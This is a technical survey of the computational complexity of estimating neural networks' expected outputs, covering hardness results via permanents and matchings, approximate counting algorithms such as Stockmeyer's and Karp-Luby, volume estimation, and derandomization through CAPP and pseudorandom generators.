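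Wu and colleagues prove their theorems for polynomial activations and fixed depth, where an exact polynomial-time method already exists. Their estimator lowers the exponent in the running time. For random weights, it reaches an average squared error of order 1/n² in about n³ steps, whatever the degree of the activation.

The exact calculation becomes #P-hard when the depth can grow with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Squaring units can multiply two numbers, because

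ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4.

Each layer can multiply its inputs in pairs, so log₂ n layers can multiply n weighted sums together. The average of such a product can count the perfect matchings of a graph, which are the ways of pairing up all its vertices along edges.

To see this, give the network one Gaussian input for each edge of the graph. For each vertex, the first layer adds up the inputs on the edges that meet there, and the later layers multiply these sums together. Expanding the product means choosing one edge at every vertex. An edge has two ends, so each input appears at most twice in a term. A term averages to 0 if any input appears only once, and to 1 if every input in it appears twice. When every input appears twice, each chosen edge has been chosen at both ends, so the chosen edges form a perfect matching. The expected output is therefore the number of perfect matchings. For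 a square with corners 1, 2, 3 and 4 and sides a, b, c and d, the product is (a + d)(a + b)(b + c)(c + d). Only a²c² and b²d² have nonzero averages, which gives the correct count of 2.

The same calculation works for any weights. Let Yᵢ = wᵢ·X be n weighted sums of the same Gaussian inputs. The average of YᵢYⱼ is Cᵢⱼ = wᵢ·wⱼ, and for four sums

E[Y₁Y₂Y₃Y₄] = C₁₂C₃₄ + C₁₃C₂₄ + C₁₄C₂₃.

For any even n, the average is a sum over all ways to divide the n indices into pairs. Each term is the product of the entries Cᵢⱼ for its pairs. Mathematicians call this sum the hafnian of C. This result follows from the partition formula that Wu and colleagues use for cumulants, which are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The formula expresses the average of a product as a sum over all ways to divide its factors into groups. For Gaussian variables with mean zero, only groups of two contribute.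 With twenty factors, the sum has about 655 million terms.

Valiant also proved in 1979 that counting perfect matchings is #P-hard, but it is easy for some graphs. Pieter Kasteleyn published a method in the 1960s that computes the count from a determinant if the graph can be drawn in the plane without crossing edges. One such graph has a vertex for each square of an 8 × 8 chessboard and an edge between each pair of neighbouring squares. Its network has 112 inputs and six squaring layers, and its expected output is 12,988,816, the number of ways to cover the board with dominoes. An estimator that recovers the graph from the weights can use Kasteleyn's method to compute this number quickly and exactly.

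### The permanent and VP ≠ VNP

Valiant's theorem on matchings is about the permanent. The permanent of an n × n matrix is the sum, over every way of choosing one entry from each row with no two in the same column, of the product of the chosen entries. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the terms. It can be computed in polynomial time, while the best known method for the permanent takes about 2^n steps. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity that computing the permanent is #P-hard even when every entry is 0 or 1.

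The expected output of a squaring network can be the permanent of any n×n matrix. The network takes one Gaussian input Xᵢⱼ for each matrix entry aᵢⱼ. The first layer computes Σⱼ aᵢⱼXᵢⱼ for each row i and Σᵢ Xᵢⱼ for each column j, and the later layers multiply all 2n sums together. By the argument for matchings, a term in the expanded product contributes to the average only if the inputs taken from the row sums are the same as those taken from the column sums, so the average is the permanent.

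In the 1970s Valiant conjectured that algebraic circuits, which only add and multiply, need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent. The class VP contains the polynomials of moderate degree that small algebraic circuits can compute. VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials, and the permanent is one of these sums.

Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the conjecture on 23 November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the lower bounds on circuit size as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) for Anthropic and exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)) for OpenAI, where Ω leaves a constant factor unspecified. Both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, but only slowly. If the constant is 1 and the logarithm and exponential have base 2, Anthropic's bound equals n² at n = 256 (65,536) and does not exceed n³ until n passes 134 million. The true circuit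 size may well be close to 2^n.

The theorem implies unconditionally that an estimator that only adds and multiplies the weights cannot compute the expected output of these squaring networks exactly in a polynomial number of steps. This limit does not apply to estimators that also compare numbers, round them or use their individual digits, and it does not rule out approximate answers.

Those extra operations may matter a great deal. Fortnow illustrates this on the blog Computational Complexity with two similar problems. Deciding whether a Boolean circuit with only two layers of gates ever outputs 1 is NP-complete, but it is easy to decide whether an algebraic circuit in VP computes anything other than the zero polynomial, because a nonzero polynomial is rarely zero at a random point from a large enough set. The theorem therefore leaves P versus NP open. Aaronson's confidence that P and NP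 differ fell from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis and rose to 96% after these proofs.

The table lists the exact complexity for each kind of network, with n the number of inputs. Each #P-hardness entry is a worst-case result.

| Architecture | Input distribution | Exact expected output |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden ReLU layer, linear output | Gaussian | Closed formula, about the cost of one run |
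| One hidden ReLU layer, linear output | Uniform bits | #P-hard; about 2^(n/2) steps per unit, or polynomial time if the weights are small integers |
| Two or more hidden ReLU layers | Uniform bits | #P-hard, even with all weights 1, 0 or −1 |
| Four or more hidden ReLU layers, no biases | Gaussian | #P-hard, even to slightly more than n binary digits |
| Polynomial activation of degree d, fixed number L of hidden layers | Gaussian or uniform bits | Polynomial time, on the order of n^(d^L) terms |
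| Squaring activation, depth logarithmic in n | Gaussian | #P-hard; includes permanents and perfect matchings |

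## Does accepting an approximate answer remove the hardness?

The answer depends on how error is measured. Sampling achieves an additive error of ε with about 1/ε² runs for any network. Guaranteeing a small relative error is NP-hard for general circuits, but it is still far easier than counting exactly, and it takes only polynomial time for several kinds of structure.

### Why relative error is NP-hard

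An estimate of a circuit's acceptance probability p with a relative error below 100% is zero exactly when p is zero. Computing such an estimate therefore decides whether the circuit accepts any input, which is an NP-complete problem. The same holds for the networks with two hidden layers that compute 3-SAT formulas. Reading the weights does not help in the worst case, because the problem is NP-complete even when the formula is given in full.

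The hardness can remain even when an accepted input is easy to find. For example, a graph with n vertices can be turned into a formula with one variable per vertex and the constraint "NOT x OR NOT y" for each edge between vertices x and y. The formula's satisfying assignments are the graph's independent sets, which are sets of vertices with no edges between them. The empty set is always independent, but finding the size α of the largest independent set is NP-hard.

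A rough count of independent sets is enough to find α, the size of the largest one. Suppose we replace each of the graph's n vertices with 2n copies, and join every copy of one vertex to every copy of another if the originals were joined. Each independent set of size s in the old graph then corresponds to M^s sets in the new one, where M = 2^(2n) − 1, because a set can include any nonempty selection of each vertex's copies. The old graph has at most 2^n independent sets, so the new total lies between M^α and 2^n·M^α. The ranges for successive values of α are almost a factor of 2^n apart, so for n = 100, an estimate within a factor of 10^15 of the true count is enough to identify α. Trevisan (2010), in *Counting Problems*, notes that approximate counting is NP-hard for formulas of this kind, in which every constraint involves only two variables.

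### Stockmeyer's algorithm

In 1983 Larry Stockmeyer showed how to estimate p to any small relative error in polynomial time with the help of an NP oracle, a hypothetical subroutine that answers any question in NP in one step. In Trevisan's version, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose m random parity constraints, as in Toda's proof. Each one fixes whether the sum of a random set of input bits is even or odd.
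2. Ask the oracle whether the circuit accepts at least 48 inputs that satisfy all m constraints. This is an NP question, because a list of 48 such inputs is a short proof.
3. Repeat with fresh constraints and take the majority answer.
4. Increase m from zero until the majority answer changes to "no". If the last "yes" came at m, return 64·2^m as the number of accepted inputs.

If the answer is "no" even without constraints, the circuit accepts fewer than 48 inputs, and a few more oracle queries give the exact number.

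Each constraint removes about half of the remaining inputs. An input satisfies all m constraints with probability 2^(−m), and the outcomes for any two inputs are independent. If the circuit accepts A inputs, the number of accepted inputs that satisfy every constraint has mean A/2^m and variance at most A/2^m. By Chebyshev's inequality, this number falls below 48 with probability at most 1/4 when the mean is at least 64, and reaches 48 or more with probability at most 1/8 when the mean is at most 32. The majority answers therefore locate A to within a factor of two.

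Suppose a circuit with 100 inputs accepts 2^40 of them, so that p is about 10^(−18). With 34 constraints, an average of 64 accepted inputs satisfy them all, and with 35 the average is 32. The answer changes between 34 and 35 constraints, so the algorithm returns 64·2^34 = 2^40. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to find one accepted input.

To reduce the error from a factor of two to 1%, the algorithm makes 70 copies of the circuit, each with its own inputs, and joins them with an AND gate. The combined circuit has 7,000 inputs and accepts a fraction A^70 of the possible strings. Taking the 70th root of an estimate of A^70 that is within a factor of two gives an estimate of A within a factor of 2^(1/70), or about 1.01.

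Real computers have no NP oracle, so programs that count the solutions of practical formulas use the same idea with a SAT solver instead. Their speed depends on how hard the constrained formulas are for the solver.

### Isolating one solution

A few more constraints usually reduce the survivors to one or none. Toda's proof relies on this case, which Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani analysed in 1986. If the circuit accepts between 2^k and 2^(k+1) inputs, adding k + 2 constraints leaves an average of x survivors, where x is between 1/4 and 1/2. The chance of exactly one survivor is at least x minus twice the average number of surviving pairs. This is at least x − x², which is at least 3/16 in this range.

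An algorithm that does not know k has to guess it, so its overall chance of success is of order 1/n. In *Is Valiant–Vazirani's Isolation Probability Improvable?*, Dell, Kabanets and colleagues prove that no efficient procedure of this kind succeeds with probability above 2/3 unless every problem in NP has polynomial-size circuits.

Isolation allows Stockmeyer's algorithm to use a weaker oracle, which only has to be right about circuits that accept at most one input, because random constraints turn any other NP question into questions of that kind. *Notes on Complexity Theory* (Katz, 2011) uses the same constraints in a simpler counting algorithm that checks only whether any accepted input satisfies them. Its estimate can be wrong by a factor of 64, but making copies of the circuit reduces that error too.

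Approximate counting is therefore much easier than exact counting, assuming the polynomial hierarchy has infinitely many distinct levels. An algorithm with random bits and an NP oracle can solve only problems in the first few levels, whereas Toda's theorem shows that exact counts can be used to solve problems at every level. *Stockmeyer's Approximate Counting Method* (2009) points out that if P equals NP, a polynomial-time algorithm can replace the oracle, so approximate counting takes polynomial time.

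Stockmeyer's algorithm may not need random bits. Shaltiel and Umans (2006), in *Pseudorandomness for Approximate Counting and Sampling*, proved that a deterministic version exists under a hardness assumption. It concerns problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time with one batch of simultaneous NP questions. At least one of these problems must require exponentially large circuits, even if the circuits may guess and check proofs for both "yes" and "no" answers. A pseudorandom generator based on that problem produces a short list of strings that replace the random bits.

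The main step in the proof strengthens the assumption to cover circuits that can query an NP oracle. A circuit that only checks proofs can confirm the oracle's "yes" answers but not its "no" answers. Shaltiel and Umans handle the "no" answers by turning the hard problem into a low-degree polynomial and evaluating that polynomial along a random curve. The share of "yes" answers on the curve is close to the overall share, which the circuit can store in advance. Once the circuit has found proofs for nearly that many "yes" answers, it treats the rest as "no", and error correction fixes the few mistakes.

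The deterministic version still needs its NP oracle, because estimating to within a relative error is NP-hard whether or not the algorithm uses random bits. Estimating to within a constant additive error is called CAPP, and similar assumptions give deterministic algorithms for it that need no oracle.

### DNF formulas

An approximation scheme is an algorithm that reaches any relative error ε in time polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the input. Several structured problems have approximation schemes that need no oracle, even when p is exponentially small. Most of these schemes still sample, but from a distribution designed around the problem's structure.

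Richard Karp and Michael Luby found one in 1983 for formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF). A DNF formula is an OR of clauses, and each clause is an AND of inputs or their negations. A clause that fixes k of the n inputs has probability 2^(−k), but the probabilities of different clauses can't simply be added together, because one input string may satisfy several clauses. Karp and Luby correct for the overlap by sampling:

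- Pick a clause with probability proportional to its own probability.
- Set its inputs so that it holds, and choose the other inputs at random.
- Count the clauses that now hold, and call this number L.

The average of 1/L times the sum of the clause probabilities equals p. An input string that satisfies L clauses can be drawn through any of them, so it appears L times as often as it should, and the factor 1/L corrects for this.

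For example, a formula might have 100 inputs and two clauses, one requiring the first 98 inputs to be 1 and the other requiring the last 98 to be 1. Each clause holds for four strings, and both hold only for the string of all ones, so seven strings satisfy the formula and p = 7/2^100, or about 5.5 × 10^(−30). The procedure produces eight equally likely combinations of a clause and a string. L is 1 in six of them and 2 in the other two, so 1/L averages 7/8. The clause probabilities add up to 8/2^100, and multiplying this sum by 7/8 gives 7/2^100, which equals p. About 600 trials give a typical relative error of 1%, while plain sampling would need about 2 × 10^33 runs for the same error.

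With m clauses, 1/L is at least 1/m, so m/ε² trials are always enough. Every accepted string satisfies some clause, so the procedure can reach all of them. This avoids the hidden error that occurs in importance sampling when the sampling distribution misses part of the accepted set.

The algorithm also works on a large scale. *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting* (Burkhardt, Harris and Schmitt, 2026) shortens each trial by drawing a random whole number R that is at least L with probability 1/L. The trial can stop once it has found more than R clauses that hold, and the fraction of trials that reach the end estimates the average of 1/L. With 100,000 variables and 100,000 clauses, the program took 12 seconds to reach 5% error with 95% confidence, compared with five and a half hours for the classic algorithm. It handled 100 million variables in about six hours.

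A ReLU network with two hidden layers can compute any DNF formula. For each clause with k conditions, one unit computes ReLU(number of conditions that hold − k + 1). The network outputs 1 − ReLU(1 − D), where D is the sum of these units. The 3-SAT networks have almost the same form, because a 3-SAT formula fails exactly when at least one of its constraints fails, and that condition is a DNF formula. If a 3-SAT network has expected output p, the corresponding DNF network has expected output 1 − p. Karp and Luby's method estimates 1 − p to any relative error in polynomial time, but doing the same for p is NP-hard. When p is 2^(−100), for example, we can't tell whether p is zero from even an excellent estimate of 1 − p.

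DNF counting also applies to the reliability of communications networks. *DNF Counting and Unreliability* (Oveis Gharan, 2026) explains how to estimate the probability that random link failures split a network of n sites. The network splits when every link in some cut fails, which gives a DNF formula with one clause per cut, but there may be exponentially many cuts. David Karger proved that at most n^4 of them have up to twice as many links as the smallest cut. These small cuts account for nearly all of the risk when failures are rare, so the estimate can ignore the rest, and plain sampling is enough when failures are common.

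### Volumes of convex bodies

Consider a detector that outputs 1 when every one of a list of weighted sums of its inputs stays below a threshold. Each condition defines a half-space, and together they define a convex region called a polytope. If the inputs are uniform on a cube, p is the share of the cube's volume that the polytope occupies. (The Alignment Research Center has studied a version with random half-spaces.)

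Such a share can be tiny even for simple shapes. In 100 dimensions, the largest ball that fits in a cube fills only about 2 × 10^(−70) of it. *A Random Polynomial Time Algorithm for Approximating the Volume of Convex Bodies* (Dyer, Frieze and Kannan, 1989) gives a method for estimating volumes like this one in polynomial time. The method needs only a membership oracle, a black box that reports whether a given point is in the body.

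Suppose the body K contains the unit ball in d dimensions and lies inside a ball of radius R. The algorithm takes the part of K inside a ball of radius 2^(i/d), for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first part is the unit ball, whose volume has a known formula, and the last is K itself. Each part has at most twice the volume of the one before, because enlarging a body by a factor of 2^(1/d) in every direction doubles its volume. A modest number of random points in each part is therefore enough to estimate the ratio of its volume to that of the previous part. Multiplying the unit ball's volume by all these ratios gives an estimate of the volume of K. For d = 100 and R = 10, this takes 333 ratios.

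The algorithm draws random points from a part by taking a random walk on a fine grid inside it. A convex body has no bottlenecks, so the walk soon spreads almost evenly. In a body shaped like two rooms joined by a narrow corridor, a walk starting in one room might take exponentially long to reach the other, and the estimate would miss half the volume. The accepted inputs of a general network can have this shape.

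The first algorithm ran in polynomial time but was far too slow to use. According to *How to compute the volume in low dimension?* (2025), later work reduced the number of oracle calls from about d^23/ε² to about d³/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, and every randomized method needs at least about d². At d = 100, the later work reduces the number of calls from 10^46/ε² to 10^6/ε². The approach extends to integrals of log-concave functions, which *Zeroth-order Logconcave Sampling* (2025) describes as a natural generalization of volume. The Gaussian density is log-concave, so the method also works for Gaussian inputs.

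No deterministic algorithm can do the same with a membership oracle, as György Elekes showed in a short 1986 proof. Suppose an algorithm queries N points, and the oracle answers "yes" for exactly those in the unit ball. The body could be the whole ball or only the convex hull of the "yes" points, which is the smallest convex body that contains them. Both fit these answers, so the algorithm must return the same estimate for both.

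The hull, however, is very small. For any x in it, at least one of the points q satisfies q·x ≥ x·x, so x lies in the ball whose diameter runs from the centre to q. That ball has a radius of at most 1/2. N such balls cover the hull, so the hull's volume is at most N/2^d of the unit ball's. For d = 100 and a billion queries, the two possible volumes differ by a factor of more than 10^21, so any single estimate is wrong by a factor of at least 35 billion in one of the two cases.

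Narayanan and Srivastava (2025), in *Deterministically approximating the volume of a Kostka polytope*, quote a sharper bound by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi, which rules out any factor better than (γd/ln N)^(d/2) for some constant γ. Neither bound applies when the algorithm can read the inequalities that define a polytope, just as lower bounds for black-box methods do not apply to weight-based estimators. But even for algorithms that can read the inequalities, Narayanan and Srivastava know of no deterministic polynomial-time method for general polytopes that guarantees a factor better than exp(O(d log d)), which is about the same as the factor with the oracle.

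### Knapsack counting and single threshold units

When the inputs are bits, the simplest case is a threshold unit that outputs 1 when w·x ≤ b. If the weights are nonnegative, each accepted input corresponds to a set of items that fits in a knapsack of capacity b, where the items have weights w₁, …, wₙ. Replacing xᵢ by 1 − xᵢ makes a negative weight positive. Counting the accepted inputs exactly is #P-hard, by the same reasoning as for subset sums.

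Martin Dyer gave a randomized scheme in 2003. It scales the weights so that the capacity becomes n², then rounds each weight down to a whole number. A table with about n³ entries is enough to count the rounded problem's solutions exactly and draw from them at random. Some of these solutions are too heavy for the original knapsack, but by less than n units. Removing the heaviest item, which weighs more than n, makes them fit. Each true solution can arise this way from at most n overweight ones, so at least one in n + 1 of the rounded problem's solutions is a true solution. Sampling from the rounded problem's solutions can therefore estimate the true count efficiently, however small p is.

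Daniel Štefankovič, Santosh Vempala and Eric Vigoda later removed the sampling altogether. Their algorithm computes T(i, a), the smallest capacity at which at least a selections of the first i items fit. These selections either leave out item i or include it, so

T(i, a) = min over a′ + a″ = a of max(T(i − 1, a′), T(i − 1, a″) + wᵢ).

Storing an entry for every a would take too much space, so the table has entries only for powers of 1 + ε/n. Each item adds a rounding error of at most that factor, so the total relative error over n items is about ε. For n = 100 and an error of 1%, the table has about 70 million entries, no matter how many digits the weights have. *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes* (Gunluk, 2026) gives the running time as O(n³ log(n/ε)/ε). It uses related deterministic methods to estimate the volume of a cube cut by a fixed number of knapsack constraints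 or certain curved ones.

A second threshold unit can make the problem NP-hard again. If one unit outputs 1 when w·x ≤ t and another outputs 1 when w·x ≥ t, both output 1 only when the weights selected by x add up to exactly t. Deciding whether such a subset of weights exists is NP-complete, so no relative error below 100% is feasible in general. If the inputs come from a solid cube instead, two such conditions with slightly different thresholds define a convex slice, and a random walk can estimate its volume.

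### Permanents

The permanent of a matrix, which is the expected output of certain squaring networks, is another #P-hard quantity that is easy to approximate if the matrix has no negative entries. For a matrix of zeros and ones, it counts the ways to match each row with a different column using only entries equal to 1. Estimating this count by sampling random matchings is impractical when valid ones are very rare. For example, the 12,988,816 domino coverings of a chessboard correspond to matchings between its 32 black and 32 white squares, and a random matching is a valid covering with probability about 5 × 10^(−29).

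In 1986 Andrei Broder proposed a random walk that changes a matching one or two edges at a time. The walk also has to pass through near-perfect matchings, which leave one row and one column unmatched, and these can be exponentially more common than perfect ones. Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda fixed this in 2004 by giving each combination of unmatched row and column its own weight, chosen so that the walk spends about one step in n² + 1 at perfect matchings. To find the weights, their algorithm starts with a matrix of ones, for which the weights have a simple formula, and gradually reduces the unwanted entries, re-estimating the weights at each stage. Stockmeyer had asked whether approximating the permanent is NP-hard. Fortnow (2005), in *Beyond NP*, explains that this algorithm makes NP-hardness very unlikely, because it would give every NP problem a fast randomized algorithm.

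*A simplified proof of the FPRAS for counting perfect matchings* (2026) cites two faster schemes from 2026 for the permanent and a scheme for perfect matchings in general graphs, whose vertices need not divide into rows and columns. None of these methods works for squaring networks with arbitrary weights. When a matrix has negative entries, the terms of its permanent can cancel, and the products of its entries no longer define probabilities for a random walk. Even deciding the sign of the permanent is then hard, as *Structural Corrections to the Bethe Approximation of the Permanent* (2026) notes.

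Deterministic algorithms for the permanent are much less accurate, but they improved quickly in 2026. The best guaranteed factor was e^n in 1998 and about 1.41^n just before 2026. *A deterministic (1+ε)^n approximation for the permanent of a nonnegative matrix* (2026) brought the base as close to 1 as desired. *Subexponential Approximation of the Permanent in Deterministic Polynomial Time* (Kudria, Luo and Majid, 2026) then reached a factor of exp(O(n(log log n)²/log n)), which is smaller than c^n for every constant c above 1 when n is large enough.

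Kudria and colleagues replace the sum over perfect matchings with a sum over all matchings, which is easier to approximate, and choose new edge weights that keep the two sums close. Their example is a 2 × 2 matrix with δ and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, whose permanent is δ. Changing both diagonal entries to 3 gives the four matchings weights of 1, 3, 3 and 9, for a total of 16. Multiplying by δ/9 restores the perfect matching's original weight and gives an upper bound of 16δ/9, which is within a factor of 1.8 of the permanent however small δ is. Allowing larger edge weights generally tightens the bound but makes the sum slower to compute, and this trade-off determines the final accuracy.

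A modest further improvement would give a full deterministic approximation scheme. Placing r copies of a matrix along the diagonal of a larger one raises the permanent to the power r, and taking the rth root of the estimate shrinks the error, as in Stockmeyer's algorithm. For example, a guaranteed factor of exp(n^0.9) would become 1 + ε with about n^9/ε^10 copies. The new bound improves on exp(n) by only a logarithmic factor in the exponent, so reaching 1 + ε would take exponentially many copies.

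### Counting without sampling

Deterministic schemes exist for many spin systems. These are models from physics in which each vertex of a graph takes one of a few states, and neighbours' states affect each other's probabilities. The count is a product of conditional probabilities, one for each vertex. In some systems the influence of other vertices fades exponentially with distance, and an algorithm can compute each probability from a small neighbourhood without drawing any samples. *Spatial Mixing and Deterministic Approximate Counting of Multi-spin Systems* (2026) lists several other techniques, including one that replaces a Markov chain's random choices with deterministic calculations.

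Until recently, the running times of many of these algorithms grew rapidly with the number of neighbours a vertex could have, because the algorithms listed every local configuration. For several standard systems, *Deterministic Approximate Counting Beyond Bounded Degree* (2026) gives schemes whose running time has an exponent that does not depend on that number.

The line between easy and hard cases can be sharp. In 2006, Dror Weitz found a deterministic algorithm that efficiently approximates the number of independent sets in a graph when no vertex has more than five neighbours. Allan Sly proved in 2010 that approximating this number is NP-hard when vertices may have six neighbours.

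## Could a deterministic method match sampling on every network?

Most complexity theorists believe that, for additive error, a deterministic method can match sampling on every network, up to a polynomial factor in running time. The main argument assumes lower bounds on circuit size that nobody has proved. Conditional evidence also suggests that the factor must be large in the worst case, close to the length of the network's description. That limit would apply to any mechanistic estimator that makes no random choices.

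### The circuit acceptance probability problem

The circuit acceptance probability problem (CAPP) is to estimate a circuit's acceptance probability p to within a fixed additive error ε. Sampling solves it in polynomial time, by Hoeffding's bound. It is an open question whether a deterministic algorithm can do the same.

This question is equivalent to a standard question about randomized algorithms. A BPP algorithm must accept each input with probability either at least 2/3 or at most 1/3, but a circuit's acceptance probability can fall between the two. Theorists therefore use promise problems, which fix the right answer for some inputs and allow any answer for the rest. The promise versions of BPP and P are called prBPP and prP.

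A deterministic polynomial-time algorithm for CAPP would imply prBPP = prP. We can write a randomized algorithm's computation on an input x as a circuit whose inputs are the random bits. The circuit's acceptance probability is the chance that the algorithm accepts x. Estimating this probability to within 0.1 is enough to tell whether it is at least 2/3 or at most 1/3.

Conversely, for any threshold t, sampling can distinguish p of at least t + ε from p of at most t − ε, so this promise problem is in prBPP. If prBPP = prP, a deterministic algorithm can solve it too. We run that algorithm for t = ε, 2ε, 3ε and so on, and return the last t before the first "no", or zero if the first answer is "no". A "yes" at t means p is above t − ε, and a "no" at t + ε means p is below t + 2ε, so the result is within 2ε of p.

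Chen (2022), in *Better Hardness via Algorithms, and New Forms of Hardness versus Randomness*, calls prBPP = prP widely believed. One reason is that it follows from two very different assumptions. The first is P = NP, by an argument of Clemens Lautemann that Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) reviews. Repeating a randomized algorithm and taking the majority answer gives a circuit with m inputs that accepts either all but a fraction 1/(2m) of them or at most a fraction 1/(2m). A shift flips the same set of bits in every accepted string. If the circuit accepts nearly everything, m random shifts almost always cover all 2^m strings, because the probability that all of them miss a given string is at most (1/(2m))^m. If it accepts at most a fraction 1/(2m), m shifts cover at most half of the strings. Deciding whether some m shifts cover every string is a problem in the polynomial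 hierarchy, so a deterministic algorithm could solve it quickly if P = NP.

The other assumption, which theorists find far more plausible, is that some functions are very hard for circuits.

### From a hard function to a list of inputs

A pseudorandom generator stretches a random seed of s bits into a longer string. It fools a circuit to within ε if the circuit accepts the generator's outputs with a probability within ε of p. Averaging the circuit's output over all 2^s seeds then solves CAPP. If s is a constant times the logarithm of the circuit's size, the number of seeds is polynomial in that size.

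Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson showed how to build such a generator for circuits of size S with n inputs:

1. Take a function f on strings of ℓ bits that is hard on average: no circuit of size somewhat above S computes it correctly on much more than half of its inputs.
2. Choose n sets of ℓ positions in the seed, such that any two sets share only a few positions.
3. Let the i-th output bit be the value of f on the seed bits in the i-th set.

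A small example of step 2 arranges a 25-bit seed in a 5 × 5 grid. Each polynomial of degree at most 2 over the integers modulo 5 picks out one position per column, namely its value there. There are 125 such polynomials, and two of them agree in at most two columns, so the generator stretches 25 bits to 125. (A function of five bits is too simple to fool anything, so a real generator needs a much larger ℓ.)

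The proof that the generator works starts by supposing that it does not fool some circuit C of size S. We replace the generator's output bits with truly random bits one at a time, starting from the last. After n replacements the string is uniformly random and C's acceptance probability has changed by more than ε, so some replacement must change it by more than ε/n. By a lemma of Andrew Yao, C then yields a predictor for that bit that is right with probability above 1/2 + ε/n. The predictor guesses the bit, fills the later positions with random bits, runs C on the result, and keeps or reverses its guess depending on the output.

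The predicted bit is f(x), where x is the part of the seed in the i-th set. We fix the rest of the seed at its most favourable value. Each earlier output bit then depends only on the few positions that its set shares with the i-th, so a small table can supply it. In the grid example, each table has at most four entries. Together, C and the tables form a circuit only slightly larger than S that computes f on noticeably more than half of its inputs, which contradicts the choice of f.

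In 1997 Russell Impagliazzo and Wigderson proved that worst-case hardness is enough. They assumed that some function computable in time 2^(O(ℓ)) requires circuits of size 2^(cℓ), for some constant c > 0. Later proofs encode the function's table of values with an error-correcting code. A circuit correct on slightly more than half of the encoded table could be decoded into a circuit that computes the original function everywhere. Since ℓ is proportional to log S, computing the whole table takes time polynomial in S, so prBPP = prP.

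Theorists are far from proving the assumption. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that nobody has even proved that some function in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than linearly. Anthropic's lower bound for the permanent does not prove the assumption, because it applies only to algebraic circuits and is far from exponential. A fast deterministic algorithm for CAPP would itself imply new circuit lower bounds, so proving such bounds may be unavoidable.

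Lists of this kind do require hard functions. *Hitting Sets Give Two-Sided Derandomization of Small Space* (Cheng and Hoza, 2022) discusses a weaker object, the hitting set, which is a list that contains at least one accepted input of every circuit of size S that accepts at least half of its inputs. If the list has 2^s strings, let f(x) be 0 when the (s + 1)-bit string x is the beginning of a string on the list, and 1 otherwise. Then f is 1 on at least half of its inputs. A circuit of size S that computed f would accept at least half of all strings but none on the list, which contradicts the definition of a hitting set. So f requires circuits larger than S, and if the list has polynomial length, f is hard enough for Impagliazzo and Wigderson's theorem to apply. A hitting set that an algorithm can list in polynomial time is therefore enough to estimate acceptance probabilities.

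### Why a fixed list can work

The estimator built from a generator runs the network on a fixed list of inputs, the same for every network of a given size, and averages the outputs. It never reads the weights. The method is deterministic, but it is not mechanistic because it relies on the listed inputs being typical of the others.

This does not contradict the proof that a deterministic black-box method must try almost every input. The network in that proof has to recognise the inputs on the list, so that it can output 0 on them and 1 elsewhere, which is easy if the list is short. For a bit string a, let d(x, a) be the number of positions where x differs from a. The unit

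ReLU(1 − d(x, a))

outputs 1 when x = a and 0 for every other bit string. Subtracting the sum of q such units from 1 gives a network with one hidden layer that outputs 0 on q chosen inputs and 1 everywhere else. A fixed list therefore needs more inputs than such a network has hidden units. Generators avoid this problem by producing lists that are too long for the network to store and too hard for it to compute.

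### Choosing the inputs from the circuit's code

A non-black-box derandomization uses the circuit's description to choose the inputs. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell take a function f with many output bits and compute it on the circuit's description x. They build the list of inputs from the intermediate values of that computation instead of from a hard function's truth table. If the circuit's average over the list is far from its true average, a randomized algorithm can use the circuit to compute f(x) faster than the assumed hardness of f allows.

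This allows a hardness assumption about randomized algorithms instead of circuits. Chen explains that prBPP = prP follows if f meets two conditions. First, an algorithm using little memory can generate circuits for f of polynomial size and depth n². Second, no randomized algorithm running in time n^c, for a fixed constant c, computes f correctly on infinitely many inputs. Without the limit on depth, the assumption is also necessary for prBPP = prP.

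Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient: f(x) must be hard to compute even for an algorithm that is given a summary of f(x) about √|x| bits long, where |x| is the length of x. The summary corresponds to the small tables in Nisan and Wigderson's proof. If the generator fails on x, those tables and the circuit are enough to reconstruct f(x).

Li, Pyne and Tell (2024), in *Distinguishing, Predicting, and Certifying*, showed that an equivalent problem is to remove the randomness from Yao's lemma, whose predictor needs random bits for the later positions. The task is to find a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm that reads a circuit and prints a list of predictors. For any distribution of inputs on which the circuit's acceptance probability differs by ε or more from its value on uniformly random inputs, at least one predictor must guess some bit of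 those inputs with an advantage over chance of order ε/n. They prove that such an algorithm exists exactly when prBPP = prP.

One direction of the equivalence gives a concrete estimator. It builds k input strings in parallel, adding one bit to each string at every step. Before each step, it runs the predictors for the next bit on the strings so far, then chooses the k new bits so that every predictor is right on at most a fraction 1/2 + δ of the strings. By Hoeffding's bound, a random choice can achieve this with M predictors if

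k > ln M/(2δ²),

and a standard technique finds a suitable choice deterministically, one bit at a time. If δ is below the advantage that the transformation guarantees, the circuit's average over the finished strings must be within ε of p. With n = 100, ε = 0.01, 400 predictors and an advantage of ε/n, this takes about 300 million strings, compared with about 10,000 for sampling.

This estimator does use the weights, and it doesn't have to assume that its inputs are typical, because that follows from the failure of every predictor. It is incomplete because it lacks the transformation. Li and colleagues prove that polynomial-size circuits for the transformation exist, but nobody knows how to construct them.

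A similar check is already possible for programs that read each random bit once and have little memory. Pyne, Raz and Zhan (2023), in *Certified Hardness vs. Randomness for Log-Space*, point out that earlier methods rely "blindly" on a hardness assumption and may give wrong answers if it is false. Their algorithm instead tests the generator on the given program. With truly random bits, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever state the program has reached. The algorithm measures how far the generator's outputs depart from this in each state. If the imbalance, summed over states, is at most ε at each of the n steps, the generator's estimate is within nε of the true value. If the test fails, the algorithm outputs a circuit that disproves the hardness assumption.

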